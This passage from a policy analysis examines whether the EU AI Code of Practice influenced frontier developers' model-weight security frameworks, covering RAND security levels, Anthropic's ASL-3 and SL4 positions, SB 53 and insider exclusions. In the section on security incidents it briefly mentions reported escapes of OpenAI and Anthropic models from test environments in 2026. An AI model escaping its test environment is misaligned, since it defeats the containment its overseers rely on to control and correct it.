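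The Future of Life Institute directly compared the policies of five developers with the Code's measures, including the duty to define a security goal, but did not score them. It found that Anthropic clearly defined which attackers were in and out of scope but described its measures as high-level outcomes. Google DeepMind named RAND levels 2 to 4 without specifying the measures for each. OpenAI gave only illustrative examples of security controls. The comparison's summary of xAI's measures covers misuse and loss of control but not the protection of weights. The institute found no public safety framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

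Google DeepMind had the clearest scale and Anthropic the clearest list of attackers, but according to the institute, neither set out concrete measures that an outsider could check. A RAND level alone would not solve this problem. The Code asks for both a goal and measures.

One later change is consistent with ratings influencing developers' frameworks. In an evaluation published in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues criticised Anthropic for having no security threshold for ASL-4, the safety level above ASL-3. In February 2026, Anthropic recommended roughly SL4 for the most dangerous capabilities, but only as a recommendation to the industry. The evidence that the evaluation prompted this change is weak, because it rests only on timing and Anthropic was rewriting the whole policy at the time.

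### Dangerous capabilities, state laws and security incidents

Growing model capabilities explain the best-documented security improvement, Anthropic's adoption of ASL-3 protections, better than the Code does. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require these protections, but that Anthropic prepared them because later models were increasingly likely to. Anthropic put them in place for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under its existing policy of linking safeguards to capabilities. The final Code did not yet exist, and the EU's rules would not apply for about ten more weeks.

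Google DeepMind also responded to a capability warning. The Future of Life Institute reports that after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. These cases explain the timing of companies' actions but not why a framework names SL2, SL3 or no level, because a company chooses the level before a model reaches the threshold.

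The state law SB 53 explains why Anthropic has a compliance framework and when it appeared, but the law contains no security level that a company could copy. METR links the security section of its template to the law's clause on unreleased weights, which a company can satisfy whether or not it uses RAND's levels.

Security incidents are the weakest of these explanations so far. The widely reported escapes of OpenAI and Anthropic models from test environments became public in the summer of 2026, too late to explain any wording from 2025. Anthropic's July 2026 policy was still current in early December and still recommended SL4. A company may also strengthen its defences after an incident without rewriting its framework, particularly if the framework never described those defences in detail.

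### Did the missing minimum make softening easier?

The clearest softening on weight security was Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders in May 2025, which came too early for the final Code to have caused it. The most recent EU text at the time was the third draft, which still required SL3. Anthropic might have guessed that the final Code would drop this minimum, but nothing public suggests that it did. The episode is better evidence that the draft's minimum did not restrain Anthropic's voluntary policy.

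If the final Code had kept the SL3 minimum, it would probably have affected what companies told the AI Office, and perhaps their actual security, more than what they published. Anthropic could have left the exclusion in its voluntary policy and promised SL3 in a separate document for the Office. The final Code already covers insiders, and Anthropic did not change its public wording in response.

The later changes at xAI and Google DeepMind don't support the idea either, because they concerned outside testing, monitoring and governance, which an SL3 minimum would not have covered.

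The Code's third draft required SL4 of signatories that expected state attackers, and the removal of that rule is more likely to have affected developers' frameworks. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both treat security at roughly that level as a task for the whole industry, and neither promises to reach it alone. If the rule had stayed, a signatory that expected state attackers could not have made SL4 depend on what its competitors did.

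Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies judge their own safeguards by their competitors', one company's lower standard can become an excuse for the rest. They also report the opposing view of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that a fixed threshold can disadvantage a careful company if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. This concern is the companies' reason for hesitating, but it is also the best argument for a common rule, because a minimum in the Code would have reduced the disadvantage among signatories. Some disadvantage would have remained because Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed, and a strict SL4 rule might have deterred other companies from signing.
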